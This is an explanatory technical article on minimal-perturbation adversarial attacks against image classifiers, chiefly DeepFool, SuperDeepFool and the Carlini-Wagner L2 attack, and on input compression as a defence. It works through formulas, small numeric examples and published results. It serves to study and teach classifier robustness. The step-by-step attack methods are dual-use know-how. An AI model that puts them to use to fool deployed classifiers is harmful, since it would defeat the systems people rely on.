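# Minimal-perturbation adversarial attacks and input compression as a defence

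## What is a minimal adversarial perturbation, and who is the attacker?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately and slightly altered so that a classifier gives it the wrong label. Most research concerns image classifiers, programs that name the main object in a photograph. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) shows a picture that a network labels "whale", then "turtle" after a very faint change to the pixels. Some attacks, including DeepFool, look for the smallest change that alters the label and stop there. The altered image is then only just past the boundary between the two labels, and a mild disturbance, such as saving the picture as a JPEG, usually restores the right label. Compression therefore seems a simple defence, though how much it protects depends on how far past the boundary the attack goes and on what the attacker knows.

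Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, posed the problem and introduced the term "adversarial examples". For every network they studied and every image they tried, they found a nearly indistinguishable copy that the network misclassified. With AlexNet, a photo classifier, they altered a random selection of pictures so that the network labelled all of them "ostrich". The effect depends on the direction of the change rather than simply its size. On handwritten digits, the classifier was still right about half the time when random noise made the digits hardly readable, but deliberate changes about a sixteenth as strong reduced its accuracy to zero.

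### From pixels to a label

A classifier receives an image as a list of numbers, x. A 224 by 224 colour image has three values per pixel, or 150,528 in all, each between 0 (dark) and 1 (full intensity). The network uses this list to compute one raw score for each class. These scores are called logits, and *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) writes them as Z(x). A last step, softmax, turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one. Softmax keeps the order of the scores, so the label C(x) is the class with the largest logit.

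Suppose a classifier gives an image a logit of 9.1 for "whale" and 7.4 for the runner-up, "turtle". The logit margin is the difference between the chosen class's logit and the runner-up's, here 1.7. The decision boundary is the set of inputs where the top two classes tie, so the margin is zero, and an attack has to move the image across it.

The margin is a difference in scores, while the distance to the boundary is measured in pixel values, so an image with a large margin can still lie very close to the boundary if the scores change steeply around x. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave a simple account of why this happens. If a score is a weighted sum of n pixel values, with weights of average magnitude m, then shifting every value by a tiny amount ε, up where its weight is positive and down where it is negative, raises the score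 by ε·m·n. With 150,528 values, an average weight of 0.01 and a shift of 1/255, the smallest step in an ordinary 8-bit image, the score rises by about 5.9, although no single pixel changes visibly. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks behave linearly enough for many tiny shifts to add up in the same way.

### How to measure a small change

Write r for the perturbation, the list of changes to the pixel values, so that the altered image is x + r. Two measures of its size dominate the literature:

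- the L2 norm, ‖r‖₂ = √(r₁² + r₂² + … + rₙ²), is the Euclidean length of r and counts every change;
- the L-infinity norm, ‖r‖∞ = max |rᵢ|, is the largest change to any single value and ignores how many others change.

They can rank the same two perturbations in opposite order. The table below gives an example for a 224 by 224 colour image whose pixel values have a root-mean-square of 0.5.

| Measure | Every value shifted by 4/255 | One value moved from 0 to 1 |
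|---|---|---|
| L-infinity norm | 0.016 | 1 |
| L2 norm | 6.1 | 1 |
| Root-mean-square change per value | 0.016 | 0.0026 |
| Normalised L2 (length of r divided by length of x) | 0.031 | 0.0052 |

Neither norm matches human perception well. *The Efficacy of SHIELD under Different Threat Models* (Cornelius, Das and colleagues, 2019) shows two adversarial images, one of a koala and one of the Alps, each with an L-infinity change of 16 on the 0-to-255 pixel scale. The perturbation is easy to see in the Alps image but not in the koala image, even though the Alps perturbation has the smaller L2 norm. Carlini and Wagner take no position on which measure is best.

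The last two rows of the table are included because papers report perturbation sizes on different scales, so the raw figures can't be compared directly. Szegedy and colleagues used the root-mean-square change. They reported an average minimal distortion of 0.058 for one small digit classifier, but a digit image has 784 pixels, so the L2 norm is 28 times larger, about 1.6. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues divide the length of the perturbation by the length of the image, ‖r‖₂ / ‖x‖₂, and average over the test set. *Countering Adversarial Images Using Input Transformations* (Guo, Rana and colleagues, 2017) uses the same ratio under the name normalised L2-dissimilarity. The ratio is the same whether pixels run from 0 to 1 or from 0 to 255, and it makes large and small pictures roughly comparable. However, an identical perturbation gets a smaller value on a bright image than on a dark one, because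 the bright image has a greater length.

### The smallest change that works

With these pieces the minimum-norm problem takes one line. For a given image x, find the r that will

minimise ‖r‖₂ subject to C(x + r) ≠ C(x).

The solution is the minimal perturbation, and Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues call its length the robustness of the classifier at x. Most versions also require x + r to be a valid image, with every value between 0 and 1. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) states the problem in nearly the same form, for several norms, but compares the new label with the true label, so an image that the classifier already gets wrong needs no perturbation.

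The most important consequence of this definition for compression is that x + r lies on the decision boundary, where the logit margin is zero. If x + r lay well inside the region of the wrong label, a slightly shorter perturbation would also produce the wrong label, so r would not be minimal. A practical attack goes only slightly past the boundary.

No formula gives the solution for a deep network. Szegedy and colleagues approximated it with a general-purpose optimiser called L-BFGS, and later minimum-norm attacks use other search methods. Any successful perturbation is at least as large as the true minimum, so its size is an upper bound on that minimum.

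The problem as written is untargeted, meaning that any wrong label counts as a success. In a targeted attack, the attacker chooses a wrong class t in advance, and the condition becomes C(x + r) = t. Szegedy and colleagues posed the problem in this form. Carlini and Wagner also consider only targeted attacks, though one can run theirs against every wrong class and keep the result nearest the original. A targeted perturbation can never be shorter than the best untargeted one, but it may cause a more serious error. ImageNet, the standard collection of photographs for these experiments, has 1,000 classes, some of them very similar, and Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, point out that an untargeted attack may only confuse one breed of sled dog with another.

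### The most damage within a budget

A fixed-budget attack turns the question round. The attacker sets a maximum size ε first and then looks for the perturbation within it that does the most harm:

maximise L(x + r, y) subject to ‖r‖∞ ≤ ε.

Here y is the true label and L is the loss, a number that grows as the classifier's output moves away from y. All three standard methods use the gradient of the loss, which measures how fast the loss changes as each pixel value increases.

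The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from Goodfellow and colleagues, computes the gradient once and, in a single step, moves every pixel value by exactly ε in whichever direction raises the loss: r = ε · sign(∇L). This takes little compute, and Carlini and Wagner stress that its designers aimed for speed rather than the smallest perturbation.

Iterated FGSM, which Kurakin and colleagues introduced as the "basic iterative method", takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient each time. After each step, it clips any pixel value that differs from the original by more than ε. In their experiments, each step changed each value by 1 on the 0-to-255 scale, and they used ten steps when ε was 8.

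Projected gradient descent (PGD) is essentially a more general form of the same procedure. It takes a step, then projects the result back to the nearest allowed point. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) started PGD from random points within the budget. They ran 100,000 such starts for five test images from each of two datasets, and the final losses clustered so tightly that they conjectured no other gradient-based attack would do much better.

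*AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) describes minimal-perturbation and fixed-budget attacks as opposite ends of a trade-off between a small perturbation and a confident error. A fixed-budget attack keeps changing the input after the label has flipped, as long as the budget allows, so it tends to end up deeper in the wrong class's region.

In the ImageNet experiments in *Shield* (Das, Shanbhogue and colleagues, 2018), fixed-budget perturbations were more than twenty times as large as minimal ones, measured by L2 norm. The average was 0.0020 for DeepFool and 0.0025 for the Carlini-Wagner L2 attack, against 0.0533 for iterated FGSM and 0.0597 for FGSM, the last two with ε = 4. The paper labels these figures simply "L2", but they must be normalised, because a shift of 4/255 in every value of a 299 by 299 colour image, the size used in the experiments, has a raw L2 norm of about 8.

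Perturbations from the same attack can differ greatly in size, and one that has been scaled up is no longer minimal. Guo and colleagues multiplied the Carlini-Wagner perturbation by a constant to reach chosen strengths, and several of their main results are for an average normalised L2 of about 0.06. That is about 24 times the Carlini-Wagner figure from Das and colleagues, who declined to rescale, arguing that it would violate what the attack optimises.

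In principle, the two questions share an answer. Robust accuracy at budget ε is the share of inputs that the classifier still gets right under any perturbation up to that size, which is the share whose minimal perturbation is longer than ε. If four images have minimal perturbations of length 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.9, robust accuracy is 50% at a budget of 0.4 and 25% at 0.6. Scionis and colleagues use this to draw the whole curve of robust accuracy against budget from one set of minimum-norm attacks. They recommend this over testing at a single budget because the choice of budget can decide how defences rank. On CIFAR-10, a set of small images, 17 defences moved by at least five places when the L2 budget varied.

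### Compressing the input, and what the attacker knows about it

A compression defence leaves the classifier C unchanged and modifies its input. Let g stand for compressing an image and then decompressing it. The pair of programs that does this is called a codec, and the usual choice is JPEG, which saves space by discarding fine detail that people hardly notice. The system then reports C(g(x)) instead of C(x), and the defence succeeds on an adversarial example x + r if C(g(x + r)) is the correct label. Kurakin and colleagues proposed measuring this success with the destruction rate. Among images that the classifier labelled correctly before the attack and incorrectly after it, the destruction rate is the share that it labels correctly again once a transformation such as g is applied. Since the defender cannot tell which images have been perturbed, it runs every input through the codec. The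 lost detail can lower clean accuracy, which is the share of unattacked images that the system labels correctly.

The attack now depends on whether the attacker has planned for g. An unaware attacker knows the classifier, often including all its weights, but does not know that a codec compresses the input first. This attacker finds a perturbation r that is minimal for C, but the system applies C to g(x + r) rather than to x + r. An adaptive attacker knows the defence and designs the attack against the classifier and codec together. The minimum-norm problem for this attacker has a different condition, C(g(x + r)) ≠ C(g(x)), and in general a different solution, because the perturbation must still change the classification after compression.

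Research papers seldom use these two terms consistently. They refer to white-box, gray-box and black-box attacks, and "gray-box" in particular has no fixed meaning. For Guo et al. and Das et al., a gray-box attacker has the full model but doesn't know that a defence exists. Guo et al. acknowledge that this ignorance favours their defences. In *Keep It Real* (Räber, Aczel et al., 2025), the gray-box attacker also knows about the codec and can run images through it, but cannot compute gradients through it. That paper uses "black-box" for the attacker Guo et al. call gray-box. *Human Aligned Compression for Robust Models* (Räber, Plesner et al., 2025), an earlier paper from the same group, has no gray-box category and distinguishes attacks only by whether gradients pass through the codec.

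| Work | Label | What the attacker has of the classifier | What the attacker has of the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues | gray-box | everything | nothing |
| Das and colleagues | gray-box | everything | nothing |
| Das and colleagues | black-box | architecture at most, not the weights | nothing |
| Räber and colleagues, *Human Aligned Compression* | black-box | gradients | no gradients through the codec |
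| Räber and colleagues, *Keep It Real* | black-box | gradients or outputs | nothing |
| Räber and colleagues, *Keep It Real* | gray-box | gradients | can run it forwards only |
| Räber and colleagues, *Keep It Real* | white-box | everything | everything, gradients included |

Cornelius and colleagues, a team that includes most of the original *Shield* group, distinguish three grades of gray-box attacker. They describe the original work's gray-box attacker as knowing the architecture but not the weights, a case that Das and colleagues had called black-box. It is safer to classify attackers by whether they plan for the codec than by these labels. By that test, the gray-box attacker of Guo and colleagues is unaware, while the one in *Keep It Real* is adaptive.

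## How does DeepFool find a nearly minimal change?

For a linear classifier, whose decision boundary is flat, a short formula gives the exact minimal perturbation. A deep network has curved boundaries, so DeepFool approximates the network with a linear classifier near the current image, uses the formula to move the image, and repeats both steps until the label changes.

### The exact answer for a linear classifier

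A linear classifier with two classes can use a single score f(x) = w·x + b, where w holds one weight per pixel value and b is a constant. It chooses one class when the score is positive and the other when it is negative, so the boundary is where f(x) = 0.

A perturbation r changes the score by w·r, which equals ‖w‖₂ ‖r‖₂ cos θ, where θ is the angle between r and w. To reach the boundary, w·r must equal −f(x). The shortest r that achieves this points directly along w or directly against it, because any other direction spends part of its length on movement that leaves the score unchanged. This gives

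r = −f(x) w / ‖w‖₂²,

with length |f(x)| / ‖w‖₂. Geometrically, r is the perpendicular from x to the boundary, and x + r is the projection of x onto it.

For f(x) = 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 5, the score at the point (3, 4) is 9 + 16 − 5 = 20. The weights (3, 4) have length 5, so the boundary is 20/5 = 4 away. The formula gives r = −(20/25)·(3, 4) = (−2.4, −3.2), which moves the point to (0.6, 0.8), where the score is exactly zero. To reach the boundary, x₂ alone would have to change by 5, or x₁ alone by 6.67.

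With more than two classes, each class has its own logit and its own weights. For every class k other than the current one, let sₖ be the current class's logit minus that of k, and let vₖ be the weights of k minus those of the current class. The boundary between the two classes is where sₖ falls to zero, and its distance is

sₖ / ‖vₖ‖₂.

DeepFool computes this distance for every other class and moves to the nearest boundary by taking the step r = sₖ vₖ / ‖vₖ‖₂². The class with the nearest boundary may not be the runner-up. Suppose the runner-up's logit is 4 below the top one and its vₖ has norm 1, while a third class's logit is 6 below and its vₖ has norm 2. The runner-up's boundary is at distance 4, but the third class's is at distance 3, because each unit of movement towards it closes the logit gap twice as fast.

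### Curved boundaries and the need to overshoot

Close to any given image, a deep network behaves roughly like a linear classifier whose weights are the gradients of its logits. DeepFool uses this approximation for one step at a time:

1. Compute the logits and, for each class, the gradient of its logit with respect to the pixel values.
2. For every other class k, take the gap sₖ as before, and let vₖ be the difference between the two gradients.
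3. Find the class with the smallest sₖ / ‖vₖ‖₂ and add the step sₖ vₖ / ‖vₖ‖₂² to the image.
4. If the classifier still gives the original label, return to the first step. Otherwise stop, add up all the steps and lengthen the total by 2%.

The first step needs one gradient per class, which takes a lot of computation with ImageNet's 1,000 classes. By default, CleverHans, an open-source library of attacks, checks only the ten classes with the highest logits and stops after at most 50 rounds. Checking fewer classes saves time, but it can miss a closer boundary that belongs to a lower-ranked class.

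Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues point out that, for two classes, DeepFool is a form of Newton's method, the standard technique for finding where a function equals zero. Newton's method follows the tangent at the current point to where it reaches zero, then repeats from there. The textbook version has as many equations as unknowns and usually looks for a single point. DeepFool has one equation, f(x) = 0, and one unknown per pixel value, so the solutions form a surface. Each round takes the shortest step that solves the linearised equation.

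Polyak and Tremba (2017), in *Solving underdetermined nonlinear equations by Newton-like method*, give conditions under which such iterations converge. The gradient must not change too quickly or become too short. Near the solution, each round roughly squares the remaining error, so convergence is very fast. Farther away, Polyak and Tremba shorten the steps. DeepFool always takes full steps, for which they guarantee convergence only from starting points close enough to a solution. They also note that the solution the iteration finds need not be the one closest to the start. *A Newton-type Method for Non-smooth Under-determined Systems of Equations* (2025) extends the approach to functions that are not smooth, a category that includes many neural networks.

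A one-dimensional example shows why the attack needs the extra 2%, called the overshoot. Let f(x) = x² − 4 and start at x = 3. The score is 5 and the slope is 6, so the first round lowers x by 5/6, to 2.167. The next two rounds reach 2.006 and 2.00001. These points approach the boundary at 2 but never cross it, because each tangent reaches zero slightly before the curve does. The total change is about −1, and lengthening it by 2% gives 3 − 1.02 = 1.98, where the score is −0.08 and the label has changed.

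The overshoot is proportional to the length of the perturbation. In the two-dimensional linear example, it adds 0.08 to a perturbation of length 4, and the score goes from 20 to −0.4. For any linear classifier with two classes, the wrong class ends up leading by 2% of the right class's original margin, which is small enough for mild compression to reverse.

Taken literally, the published algorithm would never leave its loop in the x² − 4 example, because it tests the label before it applies the overshoot. Implementations solve this in different ways, and they end at different depths past the boundary:

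- CleverHans adds 0.00001 to every score gap, which makes the fourth round cross, and then lengthens the total by 2%. It ends at 1.98.
- *deepfool.py*, a third-party version for the PyTorch software library, applies the 2% in every round before it tests the label. It ends after three rounds at 1.9999, more than a hundred times closer to the boundary.

The same derivation works for other norms. For the L-infinity norm, the distance to a boundary is sₖ divided by the sum of the absolute values in vₖ, and the step moves every pixel value by that distance, up or down according to the sign of its entry in vₖ. This resembles an FGSM step, except that DeepFool calculates the step size instead of taking it as a setting. In the linear example, both coordinates move by 20/7 ≈ 2.86, whereas the L2 solution moves one of them by 3.2.

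DeepFool always moves the input towards the nearest boundary, so it works only as an untargeted attack, as the *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016) notes. The original version stops when the label differs from the classifier's first prediction, even if that prediction was wrong, so the attack may correct a mistake. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) avoids this by comparing with the true label, as Scionis and colleagues do.

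### The 2015 experiments

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues compared DeepFool with FGSM and with the L-BFGS method of Szegedy and colleagues on six networks, two trained on each of MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The table gives the average normalised L2 size of the perturbation and the time needed to produce one adversarial example. They ran the ImageNet tests on a graphics card and the others on a laptop, and report no L-BFGS results for ImageNet.

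| Network | DeepFool | FGSM | L-BFGS |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet (MNIST) | 0.20, 110 ms | 1.0, 20 ms | 0.25, over 4 s |
| Fully connected (MNIST) | 0.11, 50 ms | 0.39, 10 ms | 0.12, over 2 s |
| Network in Network (CIFAR-10) | 0.023, 1,100 ms | 0.12, 180 ms | 0.024, over 50 s |
| LeNet (CIFAR-10) | 0.030, 220 ms | 0.13, 50 ms | 0.039, over 7 s |
| CaffeNet (ImageNet) | 0.0027, 510 ms | 0.035, 50 ms | none |
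| GoogLeNet (ImageNet) | 0.0019, 800 ms | 0.047, 80 ms | none |

The comparison with L-BFGS is more informative, because both methods look for the smallest perturbation. DeepFool's perturbations were 4% to 23% smaller than those from L-BFGS, and DeepFool was more than thirty times faster. It usually needed fewer than three rounds.

The gap with FGSM is far larger, almost 25-fold for GoogLeNet, but part of it comes from how the attacks were compared. FGSM cannot find the smallest perturbation for a given image, so Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues chose the smallest perturbation size ε that made a network misclassify 90% of the images. Most images would have been misclassified with a smaller ε. FGSM also changes all pixel values equally, which suits the L-infinity norm better than the L2 norm. When the team measured both attacks by the L-infinity norm on the four smaller networks, FGSM's perturbations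 were only about two to three times as large as DeepFool's.

If a photograph's pixel values have a root-mean-square of 0.5, the GoogLeNet figure of 0.0019 corresponds to a root-mean-square change of about 0.001, a quarter of the smallest step in an 8-bit image.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also trained the four smaller networks for five more passes through the data, using only adversarial examples. Training on DeepFool examples increased the average minimal perturbation by about 50% for the MNIST networks and 40% for Network in Network, and slightly lowered the error rate on clean images. Training on FGSM examples raised the clean error rate for every network, including from 11.5% to 21.2% for Network in Network, and sometimes reduced robustness. They suspected that the FGSM perturbations were too large. To test this, they doubled and tripled DeepFool's perturbations before training,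 and the gain in robustness shrank. Very large changes can alter what a digit really is. In one of their pictures, a "1" comes to look like a "7" as the perturbation grows. However, they measured these gains with DeepFool itself, so the results do not show how the retrained networks would have fared against an attack that finds smaller perturbations.

### Why the result may not be minimal

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues describe DeepFool as greedy and do not guarantee that it finds the minimal perturbation, which is the shortest one from the original image. DeepFool instead takes the shortest step from the current point each time. When the boundary or the scores are curved, these steps can end at a different point from the one the minimal perturbation reaches.

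Let f(x) = x₁x₂, which is zero along both axes, and start at (2, 1). The nearest boundary point is (2, 0), straight down at a distance of 1. The gradient at the start is (1, 2), so DeepFool's first step goes down and to the left, to (1.6, 0.2). Its later steps go almost straight down and approach (1.575, 0). The total change has length 1.086, nearly 9% more than necessary, because the algorithm never undoes the early movement to the left.

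DeepFool can also go too far in the right direction. If it starts from x = 1 with f(x) = x² − 4 again, the score is −3 and the slope is 2, so the first step moves 1.5, to x = 2.5. This changes the label, so the attack stops there, although the boundary was only 1 away from the start.

Abdollahpoorrostam, Abroshan and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2023), in *SuperDeepFool*, a paper first titled "Revisiting DeepFool", set out two geometric conditions that a true minimum must meet:

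- x + r lies on the decision boundary, so shortening r at all restores the original label;
- r is perpendicular to the boundary at that point, which means that it is parallel to the gradient of the score there.

These conditions are necessary but not sufficient. In the x₁x₂ example, moving left from (2, 1) to (0, 1) meets both, yet it is twice as long as moving straight down.

DeepFool often meets neither condition. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues tested the first by gradually shrinking DeepFool's perturbations on a ResNet-18 network trained on CIFAR-10. The attack's success rate dropped sharply only at about 90% of the original length, whereas minimal perturbations would have stopped working as soon as the shrinking began. The perturbations were therefore typically too long by much more than the 2% that DeepFool adds deliberately.

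The second condition was tested by measuring the cosine of the angle between the perturbation and the gradient at the point the perturbation reached, where 1 means perfect alignment. DeepFool scored 0.89 on LeNet, a small, old design, but only 0.14 on ResNet-18 and 0.21 on a larger network, WideResNet-28-10. A cosine of 0.14 corresponds to an angle of about 82 degrees, so on ResNet-18 the perturbation was almost at right angles to the gradient it should have been aligned with.

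### SuperDeepFool's correction

SuperDeepFool adds a step that corrects the direction. It first runs DeepFool until the label changes. At the point it has reached, it computes v, the gradient of the new class's logit minus that of the original class's logit. It then keeps only the part of the perturbation that lies along v:

r ← (r·v / ‖v‖₂²) v.

This correction cannot lengthen the perturbation, because it multiplies the length by the cosine of the angle between r and v. If the corrected perturbation no longer changes the label, the attack runs DeepFool again from the new point and repeats the correction. Finally, a line search tries different lengths along the same direction to remove any excess. In the x₁x₂ example, the gradient at (1.575, 0) is vertical, so one correction removes the leftward drift and leaves (0, −1), the exact answer.

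Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues also tried correcting after every DeepFool step. On a small CIFAR-10 network, this reduced the median L2 norm from DeepFool's 0.15 to 0.13, whereas correcting only after the label had changed reduced it to 0.10. They tentatively suggest that correcting too often may undo progress towards the boundary.

The next table compares the two attacks on other networks by perturbation norm and average number of gradient computations per image. The norms are raw L2 lengths for pixel values between 0 and 1. Developers trained the "robust" networks specifically to withstand perturbations.

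| Network | DeepFool: median L2 | DeepFool: gradients | SuperDeepFool: median L2 | SuperDeepFool: gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-28-10 (CIFAR-10) | 0.26 | 14 | 0.09 | 25 |
| Vision transformer ViT-B-16 (CIFAR-10) | 0.29 | 19 | 0.10 | 32 |
| ResNet-50 (ImageNet) | 0.31 | 23 | 0.09 | 37 |
| ResNet-50, robust (ImageNet) | 1.36 | 34 | 0.80 | 49 |
| IBP network, robust (MNIST) | 5.31 | 43 | 1.37 | 52 |

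On the three ordinary networks, DeepFool's median perturbation was about three times as long as SuperDeepFool's, so it was far from minimal. On the robust MNIST network, DeepFool failed to change the label of 6.6% of the images, while SuperDeepFool changed the label of every image. The Carlini-Wagner attack found shorter perturbations than DeepFool on both ImageNet networks, but it needed more than 50,000 gradients per image.

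In a separate test, DeepFool was given only a line search, which shortens perturbations without changing their direction. This reduced its perturbations on an ordinary WideResNet-28-10 from 0.19 to 0.16. SuperDeepFool reached 0.10 without a line search, so most of the gain there came from the better direction. On one robust network, however, the line search alone closed most of the gap, taking DeepFool from 1.36 to 1.13, compared with SuperDeepFool's 1.09. DeepFool's 0.19 on the ordinary network differs from the 0.26 in the main comparison, although the network is of the same type.

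An inaccurate attack can also distort comparisons between networks. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues trained ResNet-18 with and without max-pooling layers, which keep only the largest value in each small patch. DeepFool's median perturbation was 0.90 with max-pooling and 0.40 without it, so by this measure pooling more than doubled robustness. SuperDeepFool's medians were 0.21 and 0.16, which indicate a much smaller benefit.

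SuperDeepFool does not guarantee the smallest change either. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues proved convergence results for the DeepFool step and the correction separately, under certain conditions, but not for the two combined.

DeepFool is no longer a leading tool for measuring robustness, and Scionis and colleagues leave it out of the pool of minimum-norm attacks in their 2026 benchmark. It is still useful when a quick route to the nearest boundary is enough. *Rectifying Adversarial Examples Using Their Vulnerabilities* (2026) runs it on images that a detector has flagged as adversarial, to recover the right label. If the first attack pushed an image only just past the boundary, the smallest change that takes it out of the wrong class will probably return it to the right one.

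## How does the Carlini-Wagner L2 attack find a smaller one?

DeepFool stops as soon as the label changes, and it never corrects the direction of its earlier steps. The L2 attack that Carlini and Wagner published in 2016 minimises a quantity that includes the perturbation's length, so it can keep shortening the perturbation after crossing the boundary. It therefore finds smaller perturbations than DeepFool, but it takes far longer.

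### From a hard constraint to a penalty

The attack grew out of the L-BFGS method of Szegedy and colleagues, which tackles the targeted problem. Ordinary optimisers can't handle that problem's condition, C(x + r) = t, because they follow gradients and the label has no useful gradient. Almost everywhere, a tiny change to the pixels leaves the label unchanged, and at the decision boundary the label jumps. An optimiser that starts from a picture of a whale therefore has no gradient to follow towards "turtle".

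Szegedy and colleagues therefore replaced the condition with a penalty. They minimised

c‖r‖₂ + loss(x + r, t),

where the loss is small when the network gives class t a high probability. The usual choice is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of that probability. L-BFGS estimates the curvature of a function from its recent gradients, and the version they used also keeps every pixel value between 0 and 1. They solved the problem for one value of c, then repeated it for others. They describe this as a search for the smallest c that works, but c multiplies the distance here, so the shortest perturbation should come from the largest c that still produces the label t.

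The penalty method is exact when the loss is convex (bowl-shaped), but a deep network's loss isn't, so the result is an approximation. Even so, the "ostrich" perturbations for AlexNet had an average root-mean-square size of only 0.0065, less than two steps on the 0-to-255 scale. Goodfellow and colleagues noted that the method found adversarial examples reliably but required too much computation to run inside a training loop.

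Carlini and Wagner kept the penalty and moved the constant to the other term:

minimise ‖r‖₂² + c · f(x + r).

Here f is zero or negative exactly when the classifier's label is t. A larger c now puts more weight on changing the label and less on staying close to the original.

### What the constant c does

Suppose the attack can move an image in only one direction, by a distance d. The right class starts with a logit margin of 20 over the target, and each unit of distance closes the gap by 5, so the boundary is at d = 4. If f is the remaining gap, or zero once the gap has closed, the attack minimises

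d² + c · max(20 − 5d, 0).

Before the boundary, the slope of this expression is 2d − 5c, which is zero at d = 2.5c. A small c therefore leaves the image partway to the boundary. At c = 1.6, the solution reaches the boundary at d = 4. A larger c doesn't move it any farther, because past the boundary the second term is zero and the remaining term, d², increases with d.

| c | Solution d | Remaining margin |
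|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1 | 15 |
| 1 | 2.5 | 7.5 |
| 1.6 | 4 | 0 |
| 10 | 4 | 0 |
| 100 | 4 | 0 |

On a real network, setting c to a million and skipping the search works badly, even though it would work in this example. When Carlini and Wagner tried values from 0.01 to 100 on MNIST, the attack rarely succeeded below 0.1, and above 1 it always succeeded but found longer perturbations.

Carlini and Wagner attribute this to the optimiser being too greedy in its first few steps. When c is large, it almost ignores distance and moves in the direction that reduces f fastest. In one dimension, only one direction reduces f, but in an image with thousands of pixel values and curved scores, the fastest way down may lead to a distant part of the boundary. DeepFool's early steps can go wrong in a similar way.

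Zhang, Avrithis and colleagues (2019) point out in *Walking on the Edge* that a large c also makes the search unstable near the boundary. Once the target class wins, the penalty vanishes and the distance term pulls the image back across the boundary, where the penalty returns. In the one-dimensional example, take plain gradient descent with a step size of 0.01 and an image at d = 3.99, just short of the boundary. With c = 2, the next step moves it to 4.01. With c = 100, the next step moves it to 8.91, and it needs 40 more steps to return across the boundary.

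As a rule of thumb, Carlini and Wagner therefore look for the smallest c that works. In 70% of cases, the resulting perturbation was within 5% of the best one they found with any c, and in 98% of cases it was within 30%.

### Seven ways to measure the remaining gap

Carlini and Wagner compared seven candidates for f on 1,000 random instances, trying 20 values of c for each and running 10,000 optimiser steps per value. They targeted a random wrong class, and also every wrong class in turn to find the easiest and the hardest. For MNIST, the table below gives the mean L2 distance of successful attacks and the success rate. In the formulas, pₜ and Zₜ are the target's probability and logit, and pₒ and Zₒ are the highest probability and logit among the other classes. Softplus, log(1 + eᵃ), is a smooth version of max(a, 0).

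| Function | Easiest target | Random target | Hardest target |
|---|---|---|---|
| f₁: cross-entropy | 2.46, 100% | 4.35, 100% | 7.76, 100% |
| f₂: max(pₒ − pₜ, 0) | 4.55, 80% | 3.22, 44% | 2.93, 18% |
| f₃: softplus(pₒ − pₜ) − log 2 | 4.54, 77% | 3.47, 44% | 3.09, 17% |
| f₄: max(0.5 − pₜ, 0) | 5.01, 86% | 4.03, 55% | 3.55, 24% |
| f₅: loss on the logarithm of the probability | 1.97, 100% | 3.58, 100% | 6.42, 100% |
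| f₆: max(Zₒ − Zₜ, 0) | 1.94, 100% | 3.47, 100% | 6.03, 100% |
| f₇: softplus(Zₒ − Zₜ) − log 2 | 1.96, 100% | 3.53, 100% | 6.20, 100% |

The table describes f₁ and f₅ in words because the final paper's formulas for them can't be right. The f₁ formula decreases as the target becomes less likely, and the f₅ formula takes the logarithm of a number that is never positive.

Carlini and Wagner chose f₆, which had the shortest distances of the four functions that always succeeded. They call cross-entropy the worst performer of the seven, but their own figures contradict this. Cross-entropy never failed, and its perturbations were 25% to 29% longer than those from f₆, whereas f₂, f₃ and f₄ failed on at least 14% of the easiest targets and at least three quarters of the hardest. The short mean distances for f₂, f₃ and f₄ on the hardest targets are misleading because they leave out failed attacks.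 The claim about cross-entropy may be left over from the paper's first version, where Carlini and Wagner stated the problem in untargeted form. In that version, cross-entropy did have the longest mean distance, 2.03 against 1.11 for f₆, although f₂, f₃ and f₄ again failed far more often.

The three unreliable functions all use probabilities, which barely change when the classifier is confident. If the one-dimensional example has only two classes, the target's probability at a margin of 20 is about two in a billion. When the image is a quarter of the way to the boundary, the probability is only three in ten million. Over that distance, f₄ hardly changes from 0.5, while f₆ falls from 20 to 15.

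This makes it impossible to choose one good value of c for f₄. The constant has to be enormous to change the image at all, but it is then far too large near the boundary, where the probability changes quickly. Carlini and Wagner found that the average c for f₄ was a million. They also found that the target's logit, unlike its probability, rose almost in a straight line between the original image and the adversarial one, with a correlation above 0.9 on the first 1,000 test images of MNIST and CIFAR-10.

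They give the same explanation for cross-entropy, but whether it applies depends on whether the attack is targeted. Zhang and colleagues note that cross-entropy is mostly flat when an untargeted attack tries to push an image out of its own class, but works fine when a targeted attack pulls the image towards a chosen class. This would fit cross-entropy's perfect success rate in the table.

Cross-entropy has another drawback, which matters more for compression. It keeps falling as the wrong label becomes more certain, so it rewards the attack for going past the boundary. A hinge such as f₆ falls in a straight line to zero and stays there, so the attack gains nothing from a more confident error and its examples end up right beside the boundary. If cross-entropy replaces the hinge in the two-class example, the solution for c = 100 moves from d = 4 to about d = 4.79, a perturbation 20% longer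 than necessary.

### Keeping the pixels valid

Most optimisers have no built-in way to keep pixel values between 0 and 1. Carlini and Wagner tested three remedies:

- Projected gradient descent takes an ordinary step and then clips any value outside the range. This can confuse optimisers that carry momentum from one step to the next, because the clipping changes the image behind their back.
- Clipped gradient descent lets the optimiser's own values leave the range and clips them only when it evaluates f. A value that has gone far outside can get stuck, since small changes to it no longer affect f.
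- A change of variables replaces each pixel value with ½(tanh(w) + 1), where w can be any number. The function tanh rises smoothly from −1 to 1, so the pixel value can't leave the range whatever w is.

A pixel value of 0.9, for instance, corresponds to w ≈ 1.1. If the optimiser raises w to 3, the pixel only reaches 0.998. The curve is nearly flat at both ends, so pixels that start almost black or almost white change slowly at first.

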